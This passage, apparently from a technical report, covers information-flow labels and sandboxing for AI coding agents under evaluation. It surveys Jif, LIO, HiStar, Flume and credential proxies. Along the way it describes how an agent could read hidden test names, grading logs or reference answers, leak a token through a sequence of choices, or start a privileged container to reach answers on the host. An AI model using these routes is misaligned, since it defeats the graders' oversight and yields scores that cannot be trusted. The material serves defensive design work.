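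Explicit secrecy is a condition designed for taint tracking, which ignores implicit flows. Schoepe and colleagues take a single run of a program and keep the assignments and outputs it carried out, but drop the tests that decided which ones to carry out. What remains is a function *g* from starting memories to outputs. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for the *g* of every possible run,

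*s*₁ =ₗ *s*₂ implies *g*(*s*₁) = *g*(*s*₂).

A short program adapted from theirs shows the difference. Here `hidden` is secret and the observer sees the output:

```
if hidden == 0: answer = 1
else: answer = 2
output(answer)
```

The program outputs 1 or 2 depending on the secret, so noninterference forbids it. Explicit secrecy permits it because the remaining steps in each kind of run produce a fixed output, whatever the starting memory. When `hidden` is 0, those steps are "set `answer` to 1" and "output `answer`", which output 1. In the other kind of run, they output 2.

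An agent can do the same thing. Suppose it has written two versions of the repair using only the task files. It then reads the grading log, sees that an attempt resembling the first version failed, and submits the second. The submitted file contains nothing from the log, so a check on the file's own label would let it through. But the submission violates noninterference, because a different log would have led to a different submission. A choice between two files reveals one bit, but repeated choices can reveal a whole secret. If each character of a 40-character token has 64 possible values, an agent that can send any of 64 harmless-looking requests could spell out the token in 40 requests.

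Schoepe and colleagues show that neither noninterference nor explicit secrecy implies the other, although people often call explicit secrecy the weaker condition. A program that outputs `hidden` if `hidden` is 0, and otherwise outputs the constant 0, satisfies noninterference because it always outputs 0. It violates explicit secrecy because one of its runs copies the secret to the output.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy for their agent system. They argue that noninterference would essentially mean forbidding any tool call that may write to a public place after any call that may have read a secret. The table above shows roughly this effect, with sinks that close permanently after a single read. The researchers consider explicit secrecy sufficient to stop most practical prompt injections when combined with safety rules, such as one that allows consequential tool calls only in a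 trusted context. Explicit secrecy is a weaker safeguard against an agent that uses a hint, because a hint is valuable mainly for the choices it leads to.

How much explicit secrecy rules out also depends on where one draws the line between data and control. Schoepe and colleagues leave that choice to whoever applies the definition. They note that the condition becomes a form of noninterference if everything counts as data, and rules out nothing if everything counts as control. The line is hard to draw for a language model. If an agent reads `SCENARIO` and then writes unusually careful code for 29 February, one can regard the code as data computed from the name, in which case it gets the label {eval} and is rejected at submission. The same code is accepted if one regards the name as having affected only the agent's choice of what to work on.

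## Labelling or removing environment variables, logs and mounts

The lattice determines what happens to labels once data has them, but somebody has to assign the first ones and the system has to store them. Both are difficult for ambient environment state, because usually nobody has listed what it contains. An operator can often avoid the problem by removing the information before the agent starts, which limits what the agent can read. Labelling the information limits this only if the system also refuses reads above the agent's clearance.

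### Environment variables

A process keeps its environment variables in its own memory. On Linux, a process usually starts a program by copying itself, and the copy then loads the new program. According to the Linux manual page *environ(7)*, the copy inherits its parent's variables, and the new program receives its variables as a list of strings of the form "name=value". A program normally looks up a variable by calling the function getenv. According to the manual page *getenv(3)*, this function searches the list and returns a pointer to the value, which is already in the program's memory.

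Looking up an environment variable needs no system call (a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system), so the kernel cannot check the lookup. The kernel can intervene only when the process starts and receives all its variables together. A value reaches the agent later, when a command prints it and the harness adds the output to the context. By then it is ordinary text, with nothing to indicate that it came from a variable.

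A label for variables therefore has to cover the whole process. In the example container, every command the agent runs inherits `SCENARIO` and `DEPLOY_TOKEN`, so every command gets the label {eval, cred}, even one that only lists the files in `/work`. With a rising context label, the agent's first command closes all three sinks. With a fixed clearance of {}, the agent can't see the output of any command.

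Existing tools don't label individual environment variables. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels processes, files and network connections from inside the Linux kernel. Its rules identify a source by program name, file path or network address, so an operator can declare the programs that receive a variable as sources, but not the variable itself.

Removing the variables is simpler, but the operator has to do it before the program starts. Linux presents each process's variables as a file, `/proc/<number>/environ`. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) explains that this file holds the variables the program started with and does not change if the program later deletes one. Suppose the launch script in the example container receives `SCENARIO`, selects the tests, deletes the variable and then starts the agent. The agent's commands no longer inherit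 the variable, but the launch script's file still contains it. The manual page's example command prints the variables of process 1, which is the first program to start in a container and may well be the launch script.

Linux checks permissions before opening this file, but processes run by the same user often pass the check. This allowed Li and colleagues to read another process's API keys under three popular harnesses. The operator should therefore run the launch script under a different account or outside the container.

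The operator also has to choose between listing the variables to remove and listing the ones to keep. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands can delete variables before each command, but only those the user names. ai-jail, a free program that sandboxes coding agents, passes on every variable by default, but in its strictest mode it keeps only a minimal list.

A list of credentials to remove would probably include `DEPLOY_TOKEN` but miss `SCENARIO`, because its name doesn't suggest a secret. Keeping only a short list of variables, such as `PATH` (the folders where the shell looks for programs) and `HOME`, removes both. Some builds will fail because they need a variable that isn't on the list, but the operator will notice and can add it.

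### Credentials that the task requires

The operator can remove `DEPLOY_TOKEN` because the agent doesn't need it to repair the booking service. Other tasks, such as installing a private software package, do require a password.

If only the installation requires the password, the agent can start after the password has been removed. OpenAI's Codex cloud, which runs a coding agent in a container, has a setup phase and an agent phase. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that secrets are available only during setup and that the service removes them before the agent phase. *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task. An operator who entered the scenario name as an ordinary variable would therefore still expose it to the agent.

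Removing a variable doesn't remove copies of its value made during setup. In Vaughan's example, the setup script stores a token in the settings of npm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. A user in the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection* describes a script that puts a GitHub token into the settings of Git, the version-control program. In both cases the shell replaces the variable's name with the token before the settings are saved, so the token stays in a readable file unless the script or the service deletes it.

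Setup-only secrets also don't help a program that needs a key while it runs. In another thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user has a Python program that calls several companies' language models and needs their keys for as long as the container exists.

A credential proxy covers that case. It runs outside the agent's sandbox, receives requests without a password, adds the password and forwards them to approved destinations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, adopted this approach after an audit found credentials in shell start-up files, configuration files that every user could read, and `.env` files. It placed a proxy container next to each agent and moved all the credentials there. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar proxy for Git in the web version of Claude Code. In the *CapSeal* prototype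 (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a trusted broker also runs commands on remote computers, so the agent never holds the key for logging in to them.

Claude Code can also give shell commands an environment variable that holds a placeholder instead of the real password. Its proxy substitutes the real password only in requests to hosts the user has allowed. A program that prints or logs the variable reveals only the placeholder.

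A proxy that inserts passwords into requests takes work to set up. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request before it can insert a password, and programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate. Anthropic warns in its deployment guide that some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature computed from the password. The proxy has to recompute that signature, which it can't do for streaming uploads.

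In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's proxy with 16 probes, all of which gave the expected result. Code in the sandbox found 20 environment variables, none of which appeared to contain a secret. It could also read its own `environ` file, which held no secrets either. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded although the code never held the token, and three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no token. With another service, the login failed because the proxy put the key in the wrong part of the request. Sixteen probes by a product's maker are weak evidence about security, but they show the method can work.

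A proxy still lets the agent do what a credential allows, such as publishing an unreviewed repair with `DEPLOY_TOKEN`. Kenney and colleagues scored threats by their own judgement on a scale up to 25. They estimated that their proxy lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges only from 20 to 15.

A sandbox often has to hold one credential because it must connect to an outside service. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* accepts that code written by the agent can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service, and limits the damage by making that key useless for anything else. It also warns that a secrets manager (a protected store for passwords) doesn't help if the launch script copies a password from it into an environment variable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, in a passage that Willison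 (2026) quotes, gives the reason for keeping credentials out altogether: a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether because of a user, an attacker or the model.

### Logs

A log is normally a file, so a program has to make a system call to open it, and the kernel can check the file's label then. Choosing that label is difficult because several programs may write to the same log over months, and a label for the whole file has to be the join of the labels on everything in it. ActPlane works this way. It does not examine file contents, and as data moves between processes and files, it adds labels but never removes them.

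Suppose a log has 1,000 lines. The grading program wrote three of them, which name hidden tests and have the label {eval}. The booking service wrote the other 997, which have the label {}. The label of the file is

{} ∪ {} ∪ … ∪ {eval} = {eval},

so an agent with a clearance of {} can't read any of the 1,000 lines. It loses 997 harmless lines, perhaps including the error message that would explain the fault. If a deployment script later adds one line containing a password, the label becomes {eval, cred}, and even a reader with clearance for {eval} loses access.

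Long logs nearly always end up restricted. If each line independently has a 0.3% chance of being restricted, a log of *n* lines stays unrestricted with probability 0.997ⁿ, which is about 74% for 100 lines and 5% for 1,000.

If each line had its own label, the agent in the example could read 997 of the 1,000 lines. But the kernel works with files and positions within files, and doesn't divide them into lines. The operator would have to bar the agent from the file and provide a trusted program that reads it and leaves out the restricted lines. The programs that write the log would have to label each line, which ordinary logging software doesn't do. An error report can also run over many lines, and its label has to cover all of them.

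Splitting the log into separate files is a compromise that takes less work. If the operator splits the 1,000 lines into ten files of 100, the three restricted lines make at most three files unreadable, so the agent can still read at least 700 lines. Giving each program its own log works better, because the agent can then read all 997 of the service's lines and none of the grading program's.

This assumes that each program writes only what its operator expects. Kenney and colleagues list execution logs and error messages among the places where systems accidentally copy passwords. Under strict rules, a service that holds a password has the label {cred}, and so does every line it logs, whatever it contains. Placeholders help too, because a service that never holds the real password can't log it.

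The operator can delete old logs, including the grading log in the example container, since the agent doesn't need to know how an earlier attempt went. The harness also keeps records. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, each task started with a fresh workspace, and the researchers cleared everything the coding agent's harness had stored except its login and a few settings. The agent does need the logs it creates while testing its repair, and these carry only the label of the processes that wrote them.

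### Mounted folders and their copies

The reference answers in the example container are in a mounted folder, `/mnt/reference`. Programs get the contents by opening files, so the kernel can check each read, and the operator can label the whole folder with one rule based on its path. But labelling by path is unreliable because someone can rename a file or mount the same folder elsewhere. *ContractWarden* (2026) mentions that Linux lets security software attach values to the kernel's record of a file. A label stored there stays with the file when its name changes, but a copy gets a new record, so software that tracks labels has to label the copy too.

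An operator who can label a folder can usually leave it out of the agent's environment instead. The grading program needs the reference answers only after the agent has finished, so the operator can mount them then or grade in another container. People seldom start with an environment that contains so little. By default, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user lists those files as blocked. Blocking shell commands from reading a file also doesn't block Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. If the user blocks only one, the agent can still read the file through the other.

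Mounting a folder read-only stops an agent from changing it but not from reading it. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that a read-only folder of source code can still expose credentials, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. Docker's agent sandboxes can run with no mounted workspace, with direct access to the user's folder, or with a private clone of a read-only repository. The clone protects the user's files from unwanted edits, but it normally includes the repository's history.

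Git history can expose deleted information because it keeps old versions of files. If somebody committed the reference answers to the booking service's repository and deleted them the next day, they would still be in the hidden `.git` folder. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which agents could read Git logs to work out how a benchmark had been built. The risk grows when several working folders share one `.git` folder, an arrangement called linked worktrees. Claude Code's sandbox and ai-jail both make the shared folder available so that Git works, and that folder can include branches unrelated to the task.

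The operator can avoid this by exporting the current files into a new repository with a single commit. However, programmers use commit history to find out when a fault appeared and why somebody wrote a line the way they did, so an agent repairing an old program may do worse without it.

Caches and temporary folders also hold copies. ai-jail keeps a user's real home folder out of the sandbox by default, but adds back several folders that tools need, including `.cache` and `.config`, and lets the agent write to them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that a long-running sandbox accumulates downloaded packages, cached credentials, temporary files and private material from earlier projects. It recommends using a new sandbox for each task, or at least rebuilding sandboxes on a schedule. If a sandbox needs files outside the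 workspace to start, it suggests allowing reads during start-up and blocking them afterwards.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) shows how a system could time such a change. The sandbox detects when a process starts a new program, such as the test runner after an installation. The operator's software can then withdraw network access and block more folders while the agent keeps working.

A mount can also defeat every other precaution if it exposes the host machine's interface for managing containers. In an example from Abdelnabi and colleagues, an agent whose own container holds no answers uses this interface to start a new container with full privileges, then reads the answers from the host's disk. If ai-jail finds Docker's interface, it passes it through by default unless users turn this off.

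### Process lists, host names and cloud metadata

A list of running processes includes the commands that started them, and one of those commands may contain the scenario's name. Rodionov's agents could recover a game's name this way. A container has its own process list, so an agent inside it can't see programs running outside, but it can see whatever the launch script starts in the container. Running the test server in a separate container keeps the server's command off the agent's list.

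The host name, or computer's name, can be just as revealing if the operator names containers after tests. ai-jail sets it to `ai-sandbox`, which reveals that the agent is in a sandbox but nothing about the task. A random name would be better for testing how the agent behaves. ai-jail can also hide the machine's permanent identification number, but this option is off by default because some programs fail without the number.

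Rented cloud machines can usually request information about themselves, sometimes including temporary passwords, from a metadata service at a fixed network address. Because the information enters the container only when a program requests it, the operator has to block the address rather than delete files. OpenAI's optional network proxy for Codex blocks such local addresses by default. Claude Code's proxy refuses host names that lead only to local addresses, but it allows a program to use a numerical address directly if the address is on the user's list of allowed destinations. In the test by Kenney and colleagues, requests to two providers' metadata services got no response.

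### Replacing names and choosing between labels and removal

Some information can't be removed because a program uses it. The launch script in the example needs a scenario name to select the tests, but the name doesn't have to mean anything. The operator could use a random alias instead, as *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* did, and keep the real name outside the agent's container. The alias should change with every run, because a permanent code eventually identifies the scenario just as a name would, as happened with the short codes of ARC-AGI-3's public games.

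The study combined aliases with separate containers and a proxy that allowed connections only to the model's provider. It describes these as engineering controls without a formal guarantee. In 15 of 8,424 task runs, agents tried the one web search route left open.

For the example container, removal is better. The operator can replace the scenario name, strip the token, delete the log and leave the answers out without removing anything the agent needs. Labels would require continuous tracking to achieve the same result. Labels are more useful when the task requires data that the agent may send only to certain places, such as customer records it must read but not send out, or a log that mixes useful errors with restricted lines. Removal also depends on the operator finding every copy before the run starts. Labels can carry over to copies made later, but only if somebody labelled the original.

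### Canaries

A canary is a random value that an operator plants where an agent doing its task honestly would never look. If the agent later reproduces the value, it has read something it was not supposed to read. Researchers already use canaries to find out whether a model was trained on a test's data. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose planting them throughout an agent's test environment and distrusting the score whenever the agent reproduces one.

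In the example, the operator could put a random 32-character string in each reference answer. If the agent copied an answer into `/work` without reading it, the submission would contain the string. An agent that read the answer and wrote its own version would probably leave the string out, so the string's absence doesn't prove that the attempt was honest.

The harness can catch more reads by searching every tool result for canaries before adding it to the context. If it only records a match, the agent still reads the data and the operator finds out afterwards. If it withholds the result, the canary acts as a simple label that stays with the text when it is copied to another file. But a command that prints only part of the file, or compresses it first, can avoid detection. For example, an agent that searches a log for "leap day" sees only the matching lines, so the operator would have to put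 a canary on every restricted line to catch it.

Environment variables are a poor place for canaries because programmers often list all of them for innocent reasons. A match would show only that the agent had run a common command, so the operator might throw out an honest attempt.

### Default labels

No operator will list every file and variable, so the system needs a rule for the unlisted ones. ActPlane labels only declared sources, so anything the operator forgot is effectively public. NVIDIA instead recommends blocking reads outside the workspace unless the operator has allowed them or a user approves each one. Wang and Zheng likewise argue that a sandbox on a developer's machine should deny access to the rest of the home folder by default.

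The stricter default seems right, because its mistakes are easier to find. If a harmless file's label is too high, a program fails and somebody investigates, whereas if the reference answers' label is too low, the only symptom may be a good score. In the example, unlisted data should therefore get the highest label, {eval, cred}, and the system should refuse to let the agent read it. If the system instead allowed the read and raised the agent's context label, reading a single forgotten file would stop the agent from sending data to any sink.

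The operator then has to list what the agent may read, but can do so by folder. Standard system folders such as `/usr` can get the label {} if they come from a public image and setup did not write anything restricted to them. The task files also get {} once the operator has checked their history. Files created during the run need no entry, since they take the label of the process that wrote them.

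| Source | Suitable measure | What it limits | Default label if unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keep a short list and strip the rest before the process starts; use random aliases for names that programs need | Reading | {eval, cred} |
| Credentials needed for installation | Setup-only secrets, with the copies deleted afterwards | Reading and use | {eval, cred} |
| Credentials needed during the work | Proxy or placeholder, with few privileges | Reading; the agent can still use the access | {eval, cred} |
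| Old logs | Delete before the run | Reading | {eval, cred} |
| Logs that the task requires | A separate file for each writer, or labels on lines behind a trusted reader | Reading, if the system refuses restricted parts | Join of the writers' labels; {eval, cred} if the writers are unknown |
| Mounted folders | Leave out, or copy only the necessary files | Reading | {eval, cred} |
| Version history, caches and temporary copies | New repository with one commit; fresh container for each task | Reading | {eval, cred} |
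| Process lists and host names | Separate containers and random names | Reading | {eval, cred} |
| Cloud metadata services | Block the network address | Reading | {eval, cred} |
| Restricted places that the agent might still reach | Canaries | Neither, unless the harness withholds results that contain one | {eval, cred} |

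## How earlier systems tracked information

Labels work only if some software keeps them attached as programs copy and combine data, which ordinary Linux does not do. Programmers and researchers have added this tracking to programming languages, operating systems and the runtimes that execute programs. Where the tracking happens determines how small a piece of data can have its own label. A compiler can label every variable, but only in programs written for it. An operating system can track any program, although it usually treats all the data inside a process as one piece.

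### Labels that a compiler checks

Denning's model determines which flows a label allows, but somebody must also decide when to lower a label. In early systems, a security officer or a program that everybody had to trust made that decision. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), gave it to the owners of the data. In their model, a label is a set of policies, each consisting of an owner and the readers that owner allows. Data labelled {Ann: Bob, Cy; Dee: Cy, Eve} may go only to Cy, the one reader on both lists. Data computed from two inputs gets the policies of both. Code that runs with Ann's authority can add readers to Ann's policy or delete it, but it can't change Dee's.

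More exactly, *L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ means that for every policy in *L*₁, there is a policy in *L*₂ with the same owner (or someone entitled to act for that owner) and no additional readers. Data may move from a variable labelled *L*₁ to one labelled *L*₂ only if *L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂. Code may declassify data from *L*₁ to *L*₂ if

*L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ ⊔ *L*ₐ

where ⊔ is the join, and *L*ₐ contains a policy with no readers for each person whose authority the code has.

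Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a tax program. Bob enters his figures, labelled {Bob: Bob}, into a program from a firm he does not trust. The program combines them with the firm's secret database, labelled {Firm: Firm}, so the finished form has the label {Bob: Bob; Firm: Firm} and nobody can read it. The program has the firm's authority, so *L*ₐ is {Firm: }. The rule lets the program lower the label to {Bob: Bob}, because the new label covers Bob's policy and *L*ₐ covers the firm's. Bob can then read the form. The rule does not let the program lower the label to {}, so it can't send Bob's figures to anyone else.

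Jif, a version of Java originally called JFlow, applies these rules when it compiles a program. A programmer writes a label next to a variable's type, or leaves it out and lets the compiler infer it. The compiler rejects the following program, adapted from Myers (1999), in *JFlow*:

```
boolean{secret} leapDay;
int{public} hint = 0;
if (leapDay) {
    hint = 1;
}
```

The compiler gives each statement a "program-counter label", which covers whatever one could learn from knowing that the statement ran. Inside the braces this label is `secret`, because the program gets there only if `leapDay` is true. The constant 1 gets the same label, so the assignment would put secret data into a public variable. After the closing brace, the program-counter label returns to `public`. The programmer could fix the error by declaring `hint` secret too, or by declassifying the value in code that has the owner's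 authority.

Checking a program before it runs also avoids the leak that Denning noted, in which refusing an operation reveals a secret. Myers and Liskov considered treating a process as permanently tainted once it has tested a secret, which is how an agent's context label works, but they thought this was too restrictive to be practical.

Jif is designed to enforce noninterference, with declassification as the only exception. If no running code has Ann's authority, nothing the program outputs to people Ann's policy excludes should depend on her data. Myers and Liskov had not proved this for the full language, whose objects and inheritance made the usual proof techniques hard to apply. Jif also does not account for what an observer could learn from timing.

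Even simple programs need the exception for declassification. A login check has to reveal whether a password was correct, so someone who tries every password will eventually find the right one. Myers and Liskov's version declassifies only the yes-or-no answer, which reveals far less than one bit per attempt if passwords are hard to guess. The code differs from ordinary Java by three annotations. Checked programs run with little overhead because the compiler removes most of the labels after checking them.

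In the example container, Jif could check a harness written in Jif but not the agent's shell commands, which aren't Jif programs. If the harness reads `SCENARIO` to select the tests, the operator could label that variable secret and the connection to the model public. The compiler would then limit what the agent reads by rejecting any harness code that sends the model the scenario's name or a value that depends on it.

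The grading log and the reference answers would reach the harness as shell command output. Jif gives such input the label the operator has assigned to the channel it arrives through, and Myers and Liskov warn that these labels must match reality. If the operator labels shell output as public, a command that prints the log passes every check, but if it is labelled secret, the model can't see the output of any command.

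### One current label for a running computation

LIO, a Haskell library that Deian Stefan, Alejandro Russo, John Mitchell and David Mazières presented in 2011, checks labels while a program runs. It keeps one current label for the whole computation, plus a clearance that the current label may not exceed. Labelled data arrives in a sealed value, which the program can store or pass on without opening it. When the program opens the value, the current label rises to the join of the old label and the data's label. From then on, the program can write only to places whose labels are at least that high.

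This is very close to a context label with a clearance, except that a program in LIO can hold data without reading it. If each environment variable were a sealed value, a program could list all of them and its current label would stay at {}. Opening `DEPLOY_TOKEN` would raise the label to {cred}. With a clearance of {cred}, an attempt to open `SCENARIO` would fail. An agent can't list its variables without raising its label, because a model has read whatever is in its context.

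A LIO program can also open a secret in a separate computation with its own current label, and receive the result as a new sealed value. The main computation's label doesn't rise unless that computation opens the result. Similarly, if the software that wrote the mixed log had sealed each line separately, the program could read the 997 harmless lines at {} and leave the other three closed. Each file in the mounted folder could also have its own label.

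LIO's designers proved noninterference for its core, leaving timing aside. The proof depends on Haskell's type system, which prevents a program from bypassing the library to open a file directly. The type system doesn't restrict shell commands, so if a harness were written with LIO, someone would still have to choose a label for everything the shell prints, as with Jif.

### Operating systems that label processes

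The *Laminar* paper describes a system that combines both approaches. It points out that tracking within a language gives no guarantees for system resources such as files and network sockets. Operating systems can control those resources but are inefficient at following data inside a program. The limit of language-level tracking is more serious for an agent with a shell, because its commands can run programs in any language.

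In *Asbestos*, an operating system from 2005, every process has a send label, which records how far data has contaminated it, and a receive label, which is the most contamination it will accept. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, give the basic rule. Process *P* may send to process *Q* only if

send(*P*) ⊑ receive(*Q*),

and when the message arrives, *Q*'s send label becomes send(*Q*) ⊔ send(*P*). Any process can create a new category of secrecy, and it can then declassify data in that category but in no other. No central administrator is needed.

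Efstathopoulos and colleagues wanted to build a web server that would keep each user's data separate even if an attacker took over part of its code. Under the basic rule, a process that served many users would soon accumulate all their labels and be unable to reply to any of them. Asbestos therefore lets one process keep a separate state, with separate labels, for each user. This takes about 1.5 pages (6 kilobytes) of memory per user.

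Because labels in Asbestos rise automatically, they can leak information. Suppose someone writes a program to smuggle one bit of the grading log to an accomplice whose receive label excludes "eval". Two helper processes send the accomplice a message every second. The program messages the first helper to signal 0 or the second to signal 1. Its message contaminates that helper, so Asbestos drops the helper's later messages to the accomplice, who learns the bit by seeing which helper has gone silent. Krohn and Tromer argue in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* that Asbestos is inherently susceptible to such channels.

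HiStar, a 2006 successor described in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, closes this channel by never raising a label automatically. A thread (a running part of a process) has to request the higher label before it can read the data. HiStar also gives each category several levels. Ordinary data is at level 1. By default, threads also start at level 1 and have a clearance of 2, so a thread can raise itself to level 2 and read a file at that level, but it can't then send the contents to the network. It can't read a file at level 3.

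An operator using HiStar can therefore decide, for each category, whether to limit what the agent reads or only what it does after reading. The grading log and the reference answers belong at level 3. Customer records that the agent needs for its work but must not send out belong at level 2. Another reason Zeldovich and colleagues included a clearance is that a program that has read a secret can still leak it slowly by varying how much processor time it uses. HiStar can prevent this leak only by keeping the program from reading the secret.

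The HiStar paper's main example is ClamAV, a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. It has to read a user's private files, and its update program has to use the network. On Linux, a compromised scanner could copy private data into a temporary file for the update program to send out. On HiStar, a 110-line program called `wrap` starts the scanner in a new category. Only `wrap` can release the scanner's results, so the user has to trust `wrap` but not the scanner.

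HiStar guarantees that data in one object can affect a less restricted object only if a thread with the right to declassify takes part. Imitating Unix requires some exceptions. For example, a shell must detect when a command has finished, even if the command has read secrets. HiStar's Unix library therefore offers optional gates that reveal when a program exits, when it needs more storage, and when it creates a file. The file-creation gate reveals the most because it includes the file's name.

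### Flume's rule for messages

Flume added similar controls to Linux in 2007, so that existing programs could use them. Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, give each process *p* a secrecy label S(*p*), which is a set of tags. The example container's "eval" and "cred" would each be a tag. Without special privileges, *p* may send a message to *q* only if

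S(*p*) ⊆ S(*q*).

Each tag *t* has two privileges. A process that holds *t*+ may add the tag to its label, and one that holds *t*− may remove it. Adding a secrecy tag allows a process to receive more data, while removing one declassifies the data it has received. Any process can create a tag, and it then holds both privileges for that tag and can pass them on.

Let D(*p*) be the set of tags for which *p* holds both privileges. Such a process could drop a tag, send a message and then take the tag back. Flume lets it skip these steps, so the full rule is

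S(*p*) − D(*p*) ⊆ S(*q*) ∪ D(*q*).

To prevent accidental leaks, a process must still specify the files and connections on which it may use these privileges. A second label, I(*p*), records trust, and its rule swaps the roles of *p* and *q*: I(*q*) − D(*q*) ⊆ I(*p*) ∪ D(*p*).

Flume treats reading a file as a message from the file to the process, and the network as a process whose labels are always empty. The table applies the secrecy rule to the grading log. The filter in the last two rows is a trusted program that holds both privileges for "eval" and picks out the harmless lines.

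| Attempted flow | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log to an agent labelled {} | {eval} ⊆ {} | refused |
| Log to an agent that has added "eval" | {eval} ⊆ {eval} | allowed |
| That agent to the network | {eval} ⊆ {} | refused |
| Log to the filter, labelled {} | {eval} ⊆ {} ∪ {eval} | allowed |
| Filter to an agent labelled {} | {} − {eval} ⊆ {} | allowed |

The agent can get from the first row to the second only if it holds eval+. Under what Krohn and colleagues call export protection, every process holds eval+ and only the tag's creator holds eval−. The agent may then read the log, but it can't send out anything afterwards. Under read protection, the creator keeps both privileges, so the agent can't read the log. They note that read protection can also prevent leaks through timing, for the same reason as HiStar's clearance.

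Flume's guarantee assumes that the Linux kernel has no faults that give an attacker full control and that programs don't leak data through timing. Krohn and Tromer proved noninterference for a formal model of Flume under similar assumptions.

### What these operating systems ran, and how fast

| System | Software it ran | Size of the trusted code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | A new web server with a database | About 28,000 lines of C in the kernel | 1.5 pages of memory per user; speed "in some ways competitive" with the Apache web server |
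| HiStar | Unix tools, a compiler, OpenSSH, ClamAV, OpenVPN | 15,200 lines of C and 150 of assembly in the kernel | Compiling its own kernel took 6.2 seconds, against 4.7 on Linux; a virus scan took 18.7 seconds on both |
| Flume | MoinMoin, a program for shared web pages | About 21,500 lines, in addition to Linux | 43% fewer pages read per second and 34% fewer edits |

The figure for Asbestos is calculated from Zeldovich and colleagues' remark that HiStar's kernel has roughly 45% fewer lines of C than Asbestos's. The three sizes are not directly comparable, because Flume also relies on the whole Linux kernel.

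Some operations slowed down much more than average. Starting a small program the usual Unix way took 7.5 times as long on HiStar as on Linux, because HiStar's library made 317 system calls (requests to the kernel) where Linux needed nine. Under Flume, individual system calls generally took 4 to 35 times as long. These delays would affect an agent that runs many short commands more than they affect a virus scanner, although a call to a language model usually takes far longer than either delay.

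The MoinMoin wiki is the best evidence that labels can protect software that wasn't designed to use them. It has about 91,000 lines of code, and it checked in 41 separate places whether a user could read a page. A programmer could have made a mistake in any of them. To run it on Flume, Krohn and colleagues changed about 1,000 lines and added a trusted launcher of about the same length. Their version still had two known bugs that let users bypass the wiki's checks, but Flume stopped both from revealing private pages. Some features, including page indexing and visitor counters, stopped working because they combined different users' data in shared files.

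The work also exposed a previously undocumented leak. In the original program, Bob could find out whether a secret page called `ReasonsToFireBob` existed by trying to create a page with that name and seeing whether the attempt failed. The page's contents stayed private, but its name alone revealed too much, like the scenario name in the example container. Flume protects a file's name with the label of the folder that contains it, and forbids a process from creating a file in a folder less secret than the process itself.

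### The example container under these operating systems

None of these systems labels individual environment variables. Under Flume, a process that starts another passes it a list of variables, and the new process gets the same label unless the first specifies a different one. If the launch script has the label {eval, cred}, the agent gets that label by default and cannot use the network. If the script holds eval− and cred−, it can start the agent with the label {} and still pass on `SCENARIO` and `DEPLOY_TOKEN`. Flume would treat this as deliberate declassification, so it would not catch the mistake if an operator had forgotten to remove the variables.

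HiStar could do somewhat better because it labels separate regions of memory. A launch script could put `SCENARIO` in a region at level 3, but ordinary programs are written to find their variables in memory they can read, so they would need changes.

Asbestos uses environment variables to tell programs the names of the communication ports they need. Knowing a port's name doesn't give a process the right to send to it, so this is safe. Putting `DEPLOY_TOKEN` in an environment variable is dangerous because anyone who knows its value can use it. For such cases, Flume has a special file that holds a privilege and the command allowed to use it. A process can run the file but never read it. If deployment depended on a Flume privilege instead of a password, the agent could start the deployment tool without learning anything secret, though it could still misuse the access, as it could with a credential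 proxy.

Flume and HiStar would force the operator to keep a separate log for each program. In both systems, a process sets a file's label permanently when it creates the file. If the log has the label {}, the grading program can't add lines about hidden tests without declassifying them. If the log has the label {eval}, the booking service can't add lines unless the service raises its own label, because both systems assume that a process able to write to a file can also learn something about its contents, such as their size.

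The mounted folder is the easiest of the three. Flume can give every file in a read-only file system the same label. If the operator gives `/mnt/reference` the label {eval} with read protection, the agent can't open an answer or list the file names. With export protection, a command could raise its own label and read an answer, but it couldn't then write to an ordinary file in `/work`. If it tried to print the answer, Flume would drop the output before it reached a harness labelled {}. In HiStar, labels belong to the stored files and folders rather than to their paths, so mounting the folder under another name gives the agent no additional access.

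### Tracking data inside a runtime

A runtime can track individual values without programmers having to label them. Perl, a language that many early websites used, has had such a feature for decades. In taint mode, turned on with the option `-T`, Perl marks all data from outside the program as tainted, including environment variables and the contents of files. If any part of an expression is tainted, so is the result. Perl stops the program if it tries to use tainted data in a shell command, or as the name of a file to write or delete.

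The purpose is to prevent a stranger's text from becoming part of a command, so the label concerns trust and not secrecy. A programmer endorses data by matching it against a pattern and keeping the part that matched:

```
if ($ENV{SCENARIO} =~ /^([a-z-]+)$/) {
    $name = $1;
}
```

Perl now treats `$name` as trusted, although it contains the same text as the original variable. Perl relies on the programmer to have thought about which text is safe when writing the pattern. It can't check this, so a pattern that accepts everything also makes the text trusted.

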